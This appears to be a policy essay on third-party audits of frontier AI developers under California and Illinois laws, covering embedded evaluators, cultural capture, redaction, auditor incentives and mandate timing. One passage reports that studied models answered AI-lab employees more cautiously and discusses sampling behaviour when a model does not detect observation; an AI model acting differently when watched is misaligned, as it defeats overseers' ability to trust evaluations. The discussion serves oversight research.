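A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 813 describes two kinds of audit, one for compliance with state law and one that assesses a system against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law defines only the compliance audit. Its definition of a verification organisation still includes the advanced expertise that the dropped audit would have used most.

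### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies to help verify whether those that had promised to slow the development of more capable models were doing so. At Anthropic, the evaluators would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

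Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports several objections. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, calls the proposal "extremely naive". He argues that access to data is not enough, because auditors can do as little with a million documents as with none. He says they mainly need access to people. But he also expects that evaluators who have a desk in the building and join the staff for Friday drinks will become reluctant to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

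Chiodo's objections are hard to meet together, because auditors who talk to staff every day will get to know them. Moving evaluators to another company after a year or two might reduce the problem, but each team would have to learn how its new company works. The on-site auditors that California is considering would carry the same risk.

Both Chiodo and Edwards distrust letting the company redact the report. Edwards expects the company to choose what to remove for political and commercial reasons, not technical ones. Anthropic has a legitimate reason to hide some details, such as a method for getting past its safeguards. An evaluator could publicly call a redaction unjustified, but readers could not judge that claim without seeing the missing text. A regulator with the full report could judge it, but Illinois officials are entitled only to a redacted copy, which is a serious weakness.

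Working inside a developer may also affect an embedded evaluator's tests, because the models Transluce studied tended to answer employees of AI laboratories more cautiously. Chiodo wants auditors to sample what a model does when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that random samples of ordinary use would reveal new problems before they cause harm. An embedded evaluator could read samples of real use and also run her own tests.

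### Auditors who depend on their clients

Auditors would have commercial reasons to be lenient even with better access and methods. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* criticises a plan from Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom. Under the plan, the government would set safety standards and license private organisations to check whether AI systems meet them. Developers who volunteered for checks would get partial protection from lawsuits, and competition would encourage the licensed organisations to improve their methods.

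Scholl compares AI auditors with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an analyst refused to give the highest rating, the bank could go to a more lenient agency. The government had certified these agencies too, but an honest agency would have lost business immediately, while a lenient one faced no penalty for years. Scholl thinks AI auditors would likewise provide the minimum the rules allow and compete on speed and price.

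An example with invented figures shows how large a penalty must be to deter lenient audits. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a client that would leave if the audit became stricter, and that leniency carries a 2% chance each year of a $20 million penalty. The expected annual penalty is 0.02 × $20 million = $0.4 million, so the auditor makes more money by being lenient. To change that, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million ÷ 0.02 = $250 million. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of just $745,000.

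The risk to their reputation may deter auditors from lax audits more than fines do. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose accounts it had approved. But frontier auditing has few potential clients, so an auditor with five clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Customers may not demand strict audits. A company that buys an AI system may bear little of the harm the system does to others and may prefer one with fewer restrictions, whereas the buyer of a building does not want it to burn down.

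Scholl's comparison fits the new laws less well than it fits Freedman's plan. Illinois does not protect developers from lawsuits in return for an audit, and California makes an audit only one piece of evidence in court. But neither state prevents a developer from choosing the most lenient qualified auditor. A regulator could assign auditors at random, which was part of the solution discussed for the rating agencies. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that was supposed to improve audit methods. That would be a real loss, but research grants could replace some of the incentive. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its Act, and a similar fee could pay state-selected auditors.

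### Mandates first or methods first

People who want immediate mandates argue that auditing will not improve without them, because a legal duty creates paying customers for auditors and gives auditors access to information that companies would otherwise keep private. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher who founded the campaign group PauseAI UK, told CBS News that governments have to take the lead because the companies probably will not act strongly enough on their own.

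One argument for waiting to require audits is that the methods are still unreliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to measure. There is also little agreement on which risks matter most or how they might arise. If a law requires a verdict anyway, auditors may give one that the evidence does not support, and the public may trust it.

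An audit can give false assurance even when the auditor has done everything correctly. A developer could easily advertise a report that it complied with the Illinois Act as proof that its models are safe. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this problem, because the agency that publishes the criteria for verification organisations must also prominently state that the criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

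Scholl's argument is also about false assurance, but it does not support waiting for better methods. If a developer can choose a lenient auditor, that auditor has little reason to use a better method once one exists. A mandate that lets companies choose and pay their auditors might therefore fail even after the science improves.

Laws can also start with modest duties that produce evidence for stricter ones. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026) examine SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench poor policies by acting early or leave society vulnerable by acting late. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. Ziosi and her coauthors expect this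 evidence to inform later laws and say California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

The three audit questions suggest an order for introducing audit requirements. Legislators could immediately require audits of whether companies follow their frameworks, since auditors know how to check records. They could add tests of specific controls, such as filters, once someone has published a procedure that different auditors can repeat with similar results. The auditors' disclaimers in the European platform audits suggest that this procedure needs to be precise. For the safety of the model itself, a law could at first require auditors to report what they tested and what they could not establish, without having to judge whether the model is "acceptably safe".

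The new laws only partly follow this order. Illinois starts with compliance, but its audit duty does not become stricter automatically. From January 2029, the emergency management agency must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends, giving legislators a regular occasion to revise the Act. California's agency must regularly review its criteria for verification organisations and take account of technological developments. Neither process guarantees stricter audits, and companies used to easy ones will have reason to oppose them.

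### Whether the laws have attracted money and people

It is too early to tell whether these laws have increased investment in audit research. The Illinois Act does not require developers to hire an auditor until 2028, and California's registry may not open until late 2027. Any growth in 2026 might also be due more to the attack on Hugging Face, or to voluntary promises such as Anthropic's, than to the laws. The Transparency Coalition thinks Virginia could attract new audit companies, but it campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on them.

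Even if the laws create a large market, much of the money may go to checking records. Mondaq points out that companies may be able to reuse audits they have already commissioned under general standards for information security and AI management. California also exempts licensed accountants from some of its rules for AI auditors, which favours the large accounting firms that already dominate the European platform audits. Their clients would be paying for evidence of compliance, and neither law requires anyone to fund research into hidden objectives or concealed capabilities. California may draw some attention to these subjects, because its verification organisations will have to report on their methods to the legislature every year.

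Qualified people may be harder to find than money. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that part of the work. Auditors would have to recruit many of these experts from the same small field as the developers. Policy experts already move to developers and to government. Since working on the Carnegie report, one author has joined Anthropic, a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI, and another author has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which helped to prepare the recommendations due in November. Developers could recruit auditors in the same way. AB 1405 bars registered auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are taking part in its audit.
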